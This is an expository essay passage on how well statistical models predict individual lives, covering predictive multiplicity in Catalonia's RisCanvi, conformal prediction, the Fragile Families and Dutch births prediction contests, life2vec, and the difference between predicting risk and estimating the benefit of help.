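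The models in Catalonia could have disagreed much more than they did. If a share s of the models is wrong about a person, two models picked at random disagree about that person with a probability of about 2s(1 − s). For models that are wrong 30 per cent of the time, average disagreement could therefore reach 42 per cent if their errors were spread evenly over everyone, but the models in Catalonia tended to be wrong about the same people. Singh and Castillo suggest that they may have reduced disagreement by allowing no negative weights and keeping only models with similar gaps in error rates between groups. These restrictions also make their figures hard to compare with the earlier ones. Models that agree can still be wrong, and typical models from the first stage of their work were right in only 65 per cent of the test cases.

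Developers can check for multiplicity without enormous effort. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) reports that a small set of models can closely approximate the disagreement among about two million, if the models in it vary in both training data and settings. Developers should check probabilities as well as yes-or-no predictions, because *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun, 2022) found that risk estimates can also vary among nearly equivalent models.

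### Is the choice between models arbitrary?

A lender can't justify rejecting an applicant by pointing to its model's accuracy if an equally accurate model would have approved the loan. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites Black, Raghavan and Barocas, who called this a "crisis of justifiability". The applicant can fairly ask why the lender used its model instead of the other one.

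Any rule with a cut-off has arbitrary effects near it. An exam board that sets the pass mark at 50 could have chosen 51, but it treats candidates fairly if it fixes the mark in advance and applies it to everyone. Human decisions also vary, since a defendant may happen to get a strict judge, whereas a single model gives the same result to two people with the same record. This is a good defence of using one rule consistently, but it gives a lender no reason to ignore evidence that a particular applicant's result depends on chance in how the model was trained. That chance matters more if every lender uses the same model, because the applicant will then get the same result everywhere. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman made this point about scale in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022).

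When two models disagree about many people, data can sometimes settle the disagreement. Suppose two models that predict heart attacks are each calibrated overall, but for the same 400 patients one gives a risk of 30 per cent and the other 10 per cent. If 80 of the 400 go on to have a heart attack, the true rate in that group is close to 20 per cent, and the hospital can correct both models. Aaron Roth, Alexander Tolbert and Scott Weinstein turned this idea into a general procedure in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2023). The procedure doesn't work when the models disagree about only a handful of people, because there are too few outcomes to show which model is wrong.

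Averaging the scores from many models is another remedy. A new set of 78 models will usually give a person nearly the same average as the old set, so the person's score depends less on chance. But a person whose average is near the cut-off can still fall on either side of it. Singh and Castillo object that averages are harder to interpret than one simple scoring rule.

A court could also use the score only when the models agree. In the two-model example, they would agree on 800 people and be right about 600 of them. Accuracy would rise only from 70 to 75 per cent, and both models would still be wrong about 200 people. The court would also have to decide by other means about the 200 people on whom the models disagree, since it cannot decline to rule on bail.

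Singh and Castillo prefer to give each inmate the lowest score that any of the 78 models produces. They base this on the legal principle that doubt should favour the accused. On the 2019 releases, the results were:

| Rule | Wrongly flagged, of those who did not return | Missed, of those who did | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi as now used | 5% | 84% | 72% |
| One new model (average result) | 43% | 17% | 65% |
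| Lowest of the 78 scores | 28% | 31% | 71% |

Predicting that nobody would return to prison would also have been right 71 per cent of the time, so the last column is a poor guide. A better one here is the average of the accuracy for those who returned and the accuracy for those who did not, which was 70.6 per cent for the lowest score and 70.0 per cent for a single new model. Most of the change is fewer false positives in exchange for more false negatives, which a higher cut-off could also produce. The result also depends on how many models the developer includes, because adding one can lower the minimum score but never raise it. Using the lowest score is a reasonable way to give inmates the benefit of the doubt, but it does not make the predictions much more accurate. For a programme that offers extra medical care, the same reasoning would favour the highest score.

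### Error bars with a guarantee

Jordan, who had complained that predictions lacked error bars, told Gomes that society would eventually need "real guarantees". He compared acting on data without error bars to "partial roulette", which he thought better than gambling with no data at all. Conformal prediction, which works with any model, including a bad one, already offered one kind of guarantee. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer had described it in *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (2005), and Jordan later co-wrote research on it.

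Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict how many days patients will stay. It applies the model to 99 held-out patients, records how far off each prediction was, and sorts these errors from smallest to largest. If the 90th error is four days, the hospital gives each new patient an interval of four days either side of the prediction. A patient with a predicted stay of six days gets an interval of two to ten days.

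The guarantee assumes that the new patient comes from the same population as the 99. If so, when all 100 errors are ranked by size, the new patient's error is equally likely to take any place. It therefore has at least a 90 per cent chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest of the original errors, in which case the interval contains the true length of stay. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but the intervals will then be wide.

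The 90 per cent is an average over patients. If nine-tenths of patients are routine and their intervals are right 95 per cent of the time, the guarantee holds even if the intervals for the remaining tenth are right only 45 per cent of the time. The 90 per cent is also an average over possible sets of 99 past patients. For any one set, the true figure will usually be between 84 and 95 per cent.

A prediction method can be accurate on average and still fail completely on rare outcomes. If only 2 per cent of patients have a heart attack, a hospital that predicts "no heart attack" for everyone meets a 95 per cent guarantee while missing every case. The hospital can avoid this by calibrating separately on past patients who did and did not have heart attacks, so that the guarantee holds for each group. Many patients then get the answer "either", which is correct but not very useful.

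With a typical risk score, a court often can't rule out either outcome for a defendant. Suppose the court gives each defendant one or both of two answers, "will be arrested again" and "won't be arrested again". It wants to include the true answer for 90 per cent of those who will be arrested again and 90 per cent of those who won't. If the model's AUC is 0.70 and the scores of the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, about 60 per cent of defendants will get both answers.

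A hospital can apply the same method to known groups, such as patients who live far away, if it has enough past patients in each, but it cannot extend the guarantee to every individual. Rina Foygel Barber, Emmanuel Candès and colleagues proved in *The Limits of Distribution-Free Conditional Predictive Inference* (2021) that, when features vary continuously, any method that guarantees coverage at every combination of feature values without further assumptions must give intervals of infinite average length.

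The guarantee also doesn't hold under distribution shift, because the new patient's error is then no longer equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. If the hospital starts sending routine patients home early and keeps only the complex ones, intervals that used to be right 90 per cent of the time could be right only 45 per cent of the time, and the hospital wouldn't find out until those patients went home.

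## How predictable individual lives are

An interval that contains the right answer 90 per cent of the time can still be too wide to use. How narrow it can be depends on how well the available records predict the outcome. Several research groups have tried to measure this for outcomes in people's lives, including school grades, evictions, births and deaths.

A prediction may be poor because the analyst has too few cases or a weak method, and more cases or a better method can help with that. Neither helps if the records lack something that affects the outcome, though new kinds of records may. Nothing can remove the error caused by chance events that no earlier record could contain.

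### Splitting the error

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, made part of this distinction exact. They consider people whose recorded features are all the same. A model has to give all of them the same prediction, and the one with the smallest average squared error is the group's average outcome. The expected squared error of any model is then the sum of two parts:

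error = (variance of outcomes among people with the same features) + (squared distance between the prediction and those people's average outcome)

Each part is averaged over the whole population. Lundberg and colleagues call the variance irreducible error and the squared distance learning error.

Suppose 100 children have identical records at age 9, and at 15 half of them have a grade average of 2.0 and the other half have 3.0. The best possible prediction is 2.5, which is wrong by 0.5 for everyone, a squared error of 0.25. A model that predicts 2.7 has an average squared error of 0.29, of which 0.25 is irreducible error and 0.04 is learning error.

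"Irreducible" here means that no method can do better with the same features and outcome. The error can come from causes missing from the data as well as from chance, since adding a feature that separated the two halves of this group would reduce the error to zero.

In the formula, the effect of more data on prediction error depends on whether it means more people or more features. Adding people reduces learning error but doesn't change irreducible error. Adding features reduces irreducible error, or at least doesn't increase it, but it can increase learning error because the model has more to learn from the same number of people.

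### Two measures of success

R² compares a model's squared error with that of a baseline that predicts the average for everyone:

R² = 1 − (model's squared error) / (baseline's squared error)

If the baseline's average squared error is 0.50 and the model's is 0.40, R² is 0.2. A perfect model scores 1, a model no better than the baseline scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. With an R² of 0.2, the model's typical miss is only about 11 per cent smaller than the baseline's.

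For rare yes-or-no outcomes, though, a model can have a low R² and still identify a real difference in risk. Suppose 6 per cent of families face eviction, and a model correctly identifies a tenth of all families as having a 24 per cent risk and the rest as having a 4 per cent risk. Its R² is only about 0.06, although one group's risk is six times the other's.

F1 is a measure for yes-or-no predictions that combines precision and recall:

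F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model with 90 per cent precision and 45 per cent recall has an F1 of 0.6, and so does a model with 60 per cent for both. F1 always lies between precision and recall, and its formula leaves out people correctly predicted not to have the outcome.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

Discussions of how predictable lives are usually start with a 2017 contest, described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020). The contest used data from a study that has followed thousands of children born in large American cities around 2000. Researchers interviewed the parents at the child's birth and again when the child was 1, 3, 5 and 9, and in later rounds they also interviewed teachers and the children. Contestants received these records, plus the outcomes at age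 15 for half of the families, and had to predict the outcomes for the other half.

The six outcomes were the child's grades and "grit", whether the household was evicted, how much material hardship it suffered, and whether the main caregiver was laid off or took part in job training. The organisers received valid entries from 160 teams. The best R² was about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for each of the other four.

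The organisers also had an expert choose four features for a simple regression: the mother's race or ethnicity, her marital status and education at the child's birth, and the outcome or a close proxy measured at age 9. The best entries could use 12,942 features but were only somewhat more accurate than this benchmark, and many entries were less accurate.

The teams used varied methods but made similar predictions. For every outcome, the two most different entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth. The teams also tended to predict poorly for the same families, usually those with unusual outcomes, such as children with very high or very low grades.

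To find out why, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families, choosing many whose child's grades had been far from the best model's prediction. A girl they call Bella had a settled childhood until her father died unexpectedly, some time after the age-9 survey. Her mother became depressed, and Bella later dropped out of school. A boy they call Charles attended an online school. During the term whose grades the study used, he worked in the basement, where he often played video games. His grade average was 1.75, while the model had predicted 3.15. His mother then stopped him from working in the basement, and his grades recovered.

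Other causes already existed at age 9, but the survey did not record them. An elderly neighbour got a girl called Lola ready for school each morning while her mother was involved in illegal activities, and Lola did better than predicted. Another child, Hennessey, answered in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four answers. In the interview she described physical fights, and her mother sometimes threw her out of the house. A model could not distinguish her from any other child who had given the same answer.

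These accounts are plausible, but people can usually find a reason for a bad school year once they know it was bad. The lead interviewer in each case did not know the child's grades, which guards against leading questions, but the families knew how things had turned out. The 40 interviews also cannot establish how much of the error came from each source. It is still informative that Lundberg and colleagues did not find a small set of missing questions that would have greatly improved the predictions. The neighbour mattered for Lola, and a landlord who built a home gym mattered for another child, but few children have a neighbour or landlord like these.

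Learning error was probably large too, because the teams had only 2,121 families to train on. Even if an expert had cut the features to 1,000 and allowed only simple effects and interactions between pairs, a model would have had 500,500 weights to estimate.

### From six outcomes to 484

Six outcomes is a small sample, and the organisers might have happened to pick ones that are hard to predict. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds...*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15. They prepared over 15,000 features from the earlier surveys and trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. They used nested cross-validation so that the data used to choose a model were not also used to score it.

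The median R² was 0.03. For 31 per cent of outcomes, R² was zero or less, so the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. The ten most predictable outcomes had an R² between 0.49 and 0.63. Seven of them were measures of height or weight. The others were the interviewer's rating of the child's skin colour, household income, and whether the caregiver was married to the child's other biological parent.

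Cantrell and colleagues then compared each winning model with a regression on a single feature, which a program picked. The median gain in R² was 0.01. Even among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, where the median R² was 0.35, the median gain was only 0.06.

The winning model's advantage was larger for height, but it disappeared when the researchers added one feature to the simple model. The winning model scored 0.62, while the simple model, which used only the child's sex, scored 0.33. Adding the child's height percentile at age 9 raised the simple model's score to 0.62. Models can predict a 15-year-old's height largely because tall children tend to stay tall.

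These results come from half the sample, 2,121 of the 4,242 families. Cantrell and colleagues are keeping the other half for a final check once they have settled their methods, so the figures may change. On the outcomes that were also in the Challenge, their models did about as well as the winners, which suggests that the automated procedure was not especially weak. They did not try newer models pretrained on many other tables, and they consider it an open question how well those would do.

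The median also depends on what the survey asked. Cantrell and colleagues had to predict items such as whether a teenager appeared nervous to the interviewer, or how many school days the teenager ate breakfast. A single answer to such a question contains a lot of noise. If only 60 per cent of the variation in answers comes from lasting differences between people and the rest is chance, even a model with perfect information about those differences could not exceed an R² of 0.6. Averaging several answers removes some of the noise, and composite scales did have a higher median R² than other outcomes (0.06 against 0.02). But 0.06 is still very low, so noisy questions are at most part of the explanation.

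Outcomes that concerned only a parent had a median R² of 0.11, compared with 0.02 for those that concerned only the child, perhaps because adults' lives are more settled. The difference remained when the researchers separated outcomes that earlier surveys had measured from those they had not.

### Births in the Netherlands

A few thousand American families may be too few to learn from, but in a Dutch contest researchers could train on about 4 million people. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports that 147 researchers used records up to 2020 to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some used government registers of the whole population, covering income, jobs, education, housing and family ties. Others used a long-running survey that also asked about health,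 values, relationships and plans for children, but had only 987 people in its training set.

| Prediction based on | F1, survey | F1, registers |
|---|---|---|
| A few demographic facts | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Stated intention to have a child | 0.64 | not recorded |
| Fine-tuned language model | – | 0.57 |
| Transformer trained on life histories | – | 0.57 |
| Best model | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Simulated ceiling | 0.86–0.94 | 0.88–0.96 |

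A transformer is the type of neural network behind modern language models. The winning model combined many decision trees, a well-established method, and neither the transformer nor the language model beat it. The best register model found 64 per cent of the people who had a child, and its predictions that someone would have a child were right 55 per cent of the time. The best survey model found a similar share, 66 per cent, but its predictions of a child were right 91 per cent of the time.

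Complex models did much better here than predictions based on a few demographic facts, so these results differ in part from the American ones. In the survey, however, predictions based on one question about people's plans reached an F1 of 0.64, and only 38 per cent of the entries scored higher.

The F1 scores of 0.76 for the survey data and 0.59 for the registers are not directly comparable, because F1 tends to rise with the base rate, and 22 per cent of the people in the survey data had a child, compared with 15 per cent in the registers. For example, a model that identifies 64 per cent of future parents and wrongly flags 9 per cent of everyone else has an F1 of about 0.60 when 15 per cent of people have a child, and 0.65 when 22 per cent do. The survey score is also imprecise, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.68 to 0.83, because the test set had only 395 people.

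Sivak and colleagues made the comparison fairer in stages. They used the registers to fill in outcomes missing from the survey's training data, which lowered the share of people with a child in that data to 15 per cent and the F1 to 0.68. Removing some parents from the test set to match the registers lowered the F1 to 0.63. On the people in the survey's test set, the best register model had a larger squared error than the survey model. The survey's advantage is therefore much smaller than the table suggests, but 4 million training cases did not make up for the questions that the registers lack.

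The contest also gives unusually good evidence about learning error. When Sivak and colleagues retrained the best register model on larger and larger samples, it improved only marginally beyond about 100,000 people. Combining the top models did not help either, and the five best register models all missed the same 21 per cent of the people who had a child. A shortage of cases therefore explains little of the remaining error, at least for methods like these.

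### How the ceiling was built

Births are useful for measuring chance because doctors know roughly how random conception is. A couple who want a child within three years have about 27 months to conceive. If their chance is 5 per cent a month, they have a 75 per cent chance of succeeding in that time, ignoring miscarriages. Of 100 such couples with identical records, about 25 would have no child by the end of the three years, and no model using those records could predict which.

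Sivak and colleagues extended this reasoning to a simulated population drawn from 1,231 women in the survey. Apart from chance, only age, partnership and the intention to have a child affected births. Every woman who had a partner and wanted a child tried continuously to conceive. The researchers gave each woman a random level of fertility, then used chance to determine when she conceived and whether the pregnancy lasted. They also assigned a few births at random to women who were avoiding pregnancy. They then fitted a model to the three features and measured its F1. Because everything else that affected births was random, they treated that F1 as the highest score a model could reach.

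The ceiling depends mostly on what share of births come from failed contraception, which nobody knows precisely. If the share is 1 per cent, the ceiling is 0.94 for the survey and 0.96 for the registers. If it is 17 per cent, the estimated share of all Dutch births that are unplanned, the ceilings fall to 0.86 and 0.88.

The true ceiling is probably lower than in the simulation, because real people change their minds, lose partners and delay trying for a child when they start a new job, and the simulation includes none of this. It could be higher, though, because genetic or medical data might predict some of the differences in fertility that the program assigned at random. Some of the gap between 0.76 and 0.86 must be due to missing information, and some to kinds of chance that the simulation left out, so the gap does not measure how much better a model could do with existing records.

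### The case for optimism: life2vec

*Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2024) is more hopeful. It cites the American contest and responds that, with data as detailed as Denmark's registers, "accurate individual predictions are indeed possible". Its model, life2vec, is a transformer trained on those registers. The model represents each person's life as a sequence of events, such as a month's salary in a particular job and town or a hospital diagnosis, much as a language model treats text as a sequence of words.

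Their main test was to predict which people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years. By their chosen measure, life2vec did 11 per cent better than the best alternative. Savcisens and colleagues' 2023 preprint, which used a narrower age range, gives these figures:

| Method | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| life2vec | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.20 |
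| Life tables | 0.56 | 0.16 |

The large improvement over life tables and logistic regression is good evidence that detailed records and flexible models can reveal things that simple methods miss. Most of the improvement did not require a transformer, since an older kind of neural network did nearly as well with the same data.

The press exaggerated this result. According to Communications of the ACM, one newspaper wrote that the model could predict a person's death with "eerily exact accuracy", and Sune Lehmann, who led the research, spent a planned holiday correcting such misconceptions. The university, DTU, also overstated the result in its announcement, *Artificial intelligence can predict events in people's lives* (2023), where it described the model as predicting "time of death with high accuracy". The test was whether people would die within a four-year period.

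In Scientific American's *Can this AI Tool Predict Your Death?*, Matthew Salganik, who had led the American contest, welcomed the new approach but pointed out that few people under 65 die in any given year, so guessing that everyone will survive is already quite accurate. According to the supplement to *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*, the figure of 79 per cent is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of deaths and the share of survivors that a model identifies correctly. Guessing that everyone survives scores only 50 per cent by this measure, so Salganik's warning is fair about accuracy in general but does not undermine the 79 per cent figure.

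A stronger criticism, which follows from the table's two columns together, is that roughly two-thirds of the people life2vec predicted would die were still alive four years later. A balanced accuracy of 0.79 means that it correctly predicted at least 58 per cent of the deaths, since it cannot have correctly identified more than 100 per cent of the survivors. With recall that high, an F1 of 0.44 requires precision of between about 28 and 36 per cent. These estimates are approximate because the figures include a correction for people whose fate is unknown.

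The actuarial researcher Michael Ludkovski objected that insurers need a risk score with an estimate of its uncertainty, not a prediction of dead or alive. The model does produce a probability of death for each person, but these probabilities will usually be far too high unless recalibrated, because its developers trained it on roughly equal numbers of people who died and people who survived. The developers also said that it was not intended for judging individuals, and reported that it identified fewer deaths the further ahead they occurred.

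Some of the model's failures resemble Bella's story. The preprint describes five people who died although the model had rated them among the least likely to die. Two had accidents, two had cancer and one had a heart attack.

Emigration was harder to predict, with an F1 of 0.13, compared with 0.05 for random guessing. The transformer that scored 0.57 in the Dutch contest was a version of life2vec, so the contest tested the approach on a new problem.

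Language models have since brought further gains. *LifeSentence* (2026) cut off people's life histories at a random point and used a language model to predict the next event and the age at which it would happen. The model got both right 35.3 per cent of the time, more than double the rate of the next-best model. That is substantial progress on this task, but the next event may be routine, such as finishing a course, and may come soon. Predicting it is different from predicting whether a particular 9-year-old will be evicted at 15.

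### Does failure to predict show that something is unpredictable?

Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, distinguished between failures that researchers could correct with enough ingenuity and a limit that even perfect predictions could not exceed. Either can produce a low R², so researchers cannot tell from the score alone which one they have encountered.

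An argument from the American contest to a real limit would go like this:

1. Many capable teams tried to predict these outcomes from rich data, and none succeeded.
2. If a good prediction were possible, at least one team would probably have found it.
3. Therefore a good prediction is probably impossible.

The second step depends on how independent the teams' attempts were. If a good model existed and each of the 160 teams had an independent 10 per cent chance of finding it, the chance that all would miss it would be about 1 in 20 million. But the teams had the same 2,121 training cases and chose from the same stock of methods. If their attempts were therefore equivalent to only five independent ones, the chance that all would miss it would be 59 per cent.

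Even if the second step holds, the conclusion applies only to predictions from those particular records. Predictions from the Dutch registers were limited partly by what governments record. The survey included a question about people's plans, and two of the leading survey models did much worse when Sivak and colleagues retrained them without it. A researcher with only the registers would have seen trees, transformers and language models all level off just below 0.6, with almost nothing to gain from more people, and might well have concluded that births cannot be predicted any better.

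Yan and Rahal (2024) argue in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* that nobody can know how much of today's prediction error is permanent. They call randomness "irreducible" only if it would remain after researchers had the right features, measured everything perfectly and found the true relation between features and outcome, and researchers cannot know when they have reached that point. They add that life trajectories might one day be "trivial to predict", and that declaring them unpredictable could discourage policies that would prevent harm.

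A failure to predict is always relative to the information used, but nobody knows whether the missing information exists or could be collected. Predicting the month in which a couple conceives might require observing events in individual cells. Whether such events are truly random or only hidden makes no practical difference to a forecaster who will never have the data. Some information that would improve predictions is also missing because people have good reasons not to share it. The Dutch organisers, for example, withheld data on prescriptions, treatments and health-care costs because they were too sensitive.

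An agency has to predict with the records it holds, so the possibility of better records does not justify a score it uses now. Even researchers with richer records have done poorly at predicting many outcomes over several years. Most of the exceptions are of two kinds that Lundberg and colleagues anticipated. One is outcomes that change slowly, such as height or income, where an earlier measurement provides most of the predictive accuracy. The other is outcomes in the very near future.

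Government agencies often predict only weeks or months ahead, which should be easier than predicting across the six years between the American surveys. They may also have far more cases, though usually fewer facts about each person. But Cantrell and colleagues trained and tested their models on children of the same age in the same years, whereas an agency has to apply a model to people who come later. An agency can find out whether its predictions are better or worse than the researchers' only by testing them on its own later cases.

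## Predicting an outcome and knowing how to change it

An agency can predict outcomes accurately and still not know whether its help improves them. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) illustrate the difference in *Prediction Policy Problems* with two decisions about rain. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella needs only a forecast, because carrying an umbrella does not affect the weather. An official considering a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether dancing causes rain, which even a perfect forecast would not show.

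They express both cases in one formula. Write X for the decision, Y for the outcome and π for the payoff, which can depend on both. The gain from a small change in the decision is

dπ/dX = ∂π/∂X + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X)

Here ∂π/∂X is the direct payoff of the decision when the outcome stays the same. Estimating it requires predicting the outcome, because an umbrella, for example, is worth carrying only if it rains. ∂Y/∂X is the effect of the decision on the outcome, and estimating it requires causal evidence. Carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the weather, so ∂Y/∂X is zero and only the prediction matters. A rain dance is useful only if it brings rain, so ∂π/∂X is zero and its value depends entirely on the causal effect.

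Kleinberg and colleagues' main example of an umbrella problem is hip and knee replacement. Recovery takes months, so the operation does little for a patient who dies within the year. They trained a model on the records of American patients who had the operation in 2010. Of the tenth of patients the model rated most likely to die, 24 per cent died between one and 12 months after surgery. Giving this group's operations to other eligible patients would avoid about 10,500 futile ones a year, but would also postpone surgery for about 38,500 people who would have lived. Even here the argument depends on some knowledge of the operation's effects, because the riskiest patients might also be the ones it relieves most. They looked for signs of this, such as more doctor's visits for joint pain, and found none.

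Many decisions about people require both predicting an outcome and knowing how to change it. A hospital that assigns nurses to patients has to know each patient's risk, which is the chance of a bad outcome without a nurse, and the benefit, which is how much a nurse would lower that chance. But the hospital sees each patient's outcome either with a nurse or without one, never both. A model trained on its records predicts what happens to patients under the care that similar patients received in the past, so its predictions may measure neither risk nor benefit.

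### Patients who looked safe because of their treatment

In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues recount that one program learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died.

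Suppose 1,000 such patients arrive each year, and 5 per cent die with intensive care but 20 per cent would die at home. A model trained on the hospital's records will correctly predict a 5 per cent risk of death for them. If the hospital then admits only patients with a risk above 8 per cent, it will send them all home, and 200 will die instead of 50. Testing the model on held-out data would not reveal the problem, because the held-out patients with asthma also had intensive care.

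Retraining would not solve the problem either. After the hospital had sent these patients home for a year, a model trained on the latest records would put their risk of death at 20 per cent, and the hospital would admit them again. Their death rate would then fall to 5 per cent, the next model would rate them as low risk, and the hospital would go back to sending them home.

The most accurate models in the original project were neural networks, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers chose logistic regression anyway, because they could see and change its weight for asthma. They feared that the networks had learned similar patterns that nobody would notice, for example about pregnant women, who might also have received unusually intensive care.

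Caruana and colleagues later trained an accurate and readable model on the records of some 9,800 of these patients. It adds up separate curves for each feature and for a few pairs of features, and its AUC of 0.857 on held-out patients was slightly higher than those of the less readable models they tried. Its curves showed low risk for asthma, and also for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, perhaps for the same reason. A doctor can delete or redraw such a curve. But it is hard to choose the right value from the records, since they contain few patients with asthma who went without intensive care, and randomly withholding that care would be unethical. Doctors are also likely to catch only the patterns that seem odd to them.

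Whether the original model is wrong depends on its use. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers it good for a health insurer but in need of repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. An insurer that expects hospitals to keep treating asthma patients as before has an umbrella problem, because it only needs to predict their outcomes.

### Choosing people by risk or by benefit

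Many organisations give help to the people with the highest predicted risk. Suppose a hospital has 100 places on a programme to prevent emergency admissions, and four groups of 100 patients who might join:

| Group | Admissions without help | Admissions with help | Admissions prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high risk | 80 | 76 | 4 |
| High risk | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Moderate risk | 20 | 14 | 6 |
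| Low risk | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The hospital prevents four admissions if it fills its places by risk and 20 if it fills them by benefit. The patients at very high risk may be too ill for the programme to help much.

Choosing whom to help by their risk works well if the help lowers everyone's risk by the same proportion. A treatment that cuts risk by a quarter prevents ten bad outcomes among 100 people with a 40 per cent risk, but only one among 100 with a 4 per cent risk. Some treatments seem to work like this. *Integrated care in patients with atrial fibrillation* reports that coordinated care for people with an irregular heartbeat lowered deaths by 12.0 percentage points in the quarter of patients at highest risk and 3.3 points in the quarter at lowest risk.

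*Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs* (Selby, Maas and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 65 reports that used randomised trials to predict who benefits from a treatment. In 23 of the 31 analyses that sorted patients by risk, the researchers reported that benefit varied with risk. In 13 of those, the proportional effect was about constant, so high-risk patients gained most in absolute terms. In the other ten, the proportional effect varied too. In five it was greatest for high-risk patients, in three it was limited to patients in the middle of the range, and in two it was limited to those at lowest risk. In medicine, risk is therefore a reasonable first guess at who will benefit most, though it isn't reliable enough to assume.

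Estimating benefit directly is harder, because the estimate is a difference between two outcomes and each patient experiences only one. Selby and colleagues judged 87 per cent of the claimed findings from risk-based analyses credible, compared with 32 per cent of those from models that estimated each patient's benefit. Their criteria favoured the risk-based method, which tests one feature chosen in advance, but the concern about chance findings is sound, because most of the benefit models tested many features and only ten of 41 were checked on outside data.

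In comparisons of the two rules, choosing by benefit has sometimes done much better. *The High-benefit Approach* (Inoue, 2025) describes a reanalysis of a large trial of intensive blood-pressure treatment. Treating everyone with a systolic pressure of at least 130 lowered the risk of cardiovascular disease by an average of 1.65 percentage points among those treated, compared with 9.36 points when treating everyone with a positive estimated benefit. But the two rules may select different numbers of people, so the comparison does not show what a clinic with a fixed number of places would gain.

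A trial of reminders to students allows a fairer comparison. American students must renew their applications for federal financial aid every year. At three New York community colleges in 2017, researchers sent reminders to a random half of 25,167 students and raised the share who applied by the deadline from 37 to 43 per cent. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, used the results to estimate what the colleges would have achieved by reminding only half the students under various rules:

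| Students reminded | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|
| The half least likely to apply | Less than a third |
| A random half | One half |
| The half with the highest directly estimated benefit | 68% |
| The half with the highest benefit in a simple model | About 75% |

Reminding the students who seemed to need it most was worse than picking names at random. The simple model assumes that a reminder multiplies every student's odds of applying by the same number. If that number is 1.3, a student with a 50 per cent chance of applying rises to 56.5 per cent, while one with a 5 per cent chance rises only to 6.4 per cent. A reminder can persuade a student who is already close to applying, but rarely one who is not.

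The simple model got most of its information from an ordinary forecast of who would apply. Reminding the students most likely to apply also worked well. So the prediction was valuable, but the colleges needed a trial to learn how to use it.

*Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) made similar comparisons with five trials, including grants to poor families in India, job training and smaller school classes. In most of them, people at higher risk benefited more on average, but risk left much of the variation in benefit unexplained. Choosing people by benefit did substantially better than choosing them by risk when the model could estimate benefit accurately, even for a policymaker who gave extra weight to the worst off. But Sharma and Wilder achieved that accuracy by giving the model part of the outcomes in advance. With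 only the available features, accurate estimates were not possible in most of the trials. The results therefore show the potential value of better information about benefit more than the improvement an agency could achieve today.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran a system that predicted which pupils would finish high school on time. It used more than 40 features, including test scores, race and family income, and labelled each pupil as low, moderate or high risk. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) evaluated the system on about 215,000 pupils whose scores dated from eighth grade, at about age 13.

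The system ranked pupils fairly well, with an AUC of 0.80. About 97 per cent of low-risk pupils graduated on time, compared with 83 per cent of those at moderate risk and fewer than 70 per cent of those at high risk. The scores understated everyone's chance of graduating, and the error was larger for White pupils. Among pupils whose true chance was 80 per cent, the average score was about 35 per cent for White pupils and 60 per cent for the others. A school that helped the lowest scorers first would therefore have put White pupils ahead of others who were just as likely to drop out.

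To estimate whether the warnings helped, Perdomo and colleagues compared pupils on either side of the cut-off between two risk labels. In effect, a pupil with a score just under 75.5 per cent was labelled "high risk" and one just above it "moderate risk". The two groups were almost identical apart from the label, so a jump in graduation rates at the cut-off would probably be due to what schools did in response. Those labelled high risk were 4.8 percentage points more likely to graduate, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −2 to 11.6 points. The comparison relied on 1,888 pupils near the cut-off, and reliably detecting an effect of that size would have taken about four times as many.

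The warnings may therefore have helped a good deal or not at all. The estimate also applies only to pupils near the cut-off, and it measures the effect of labelling pupils, not of any particular kind of help. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, the department gave schools no firm instructions on how to act on the scores, and nobody systematically recorded what the schools did. If the warnings had no effect, the data cannot show whether schools ignored them or tried things that failed.

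Earlier trials had produced modest results. Perdomo and colleagues cite one that randomly assigned about half of 73 schools to adopt a warning system. After a year, chronic absence was slightly less common, but suspensions and low grade averages were not. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) reports that the same trial reduced course failures.

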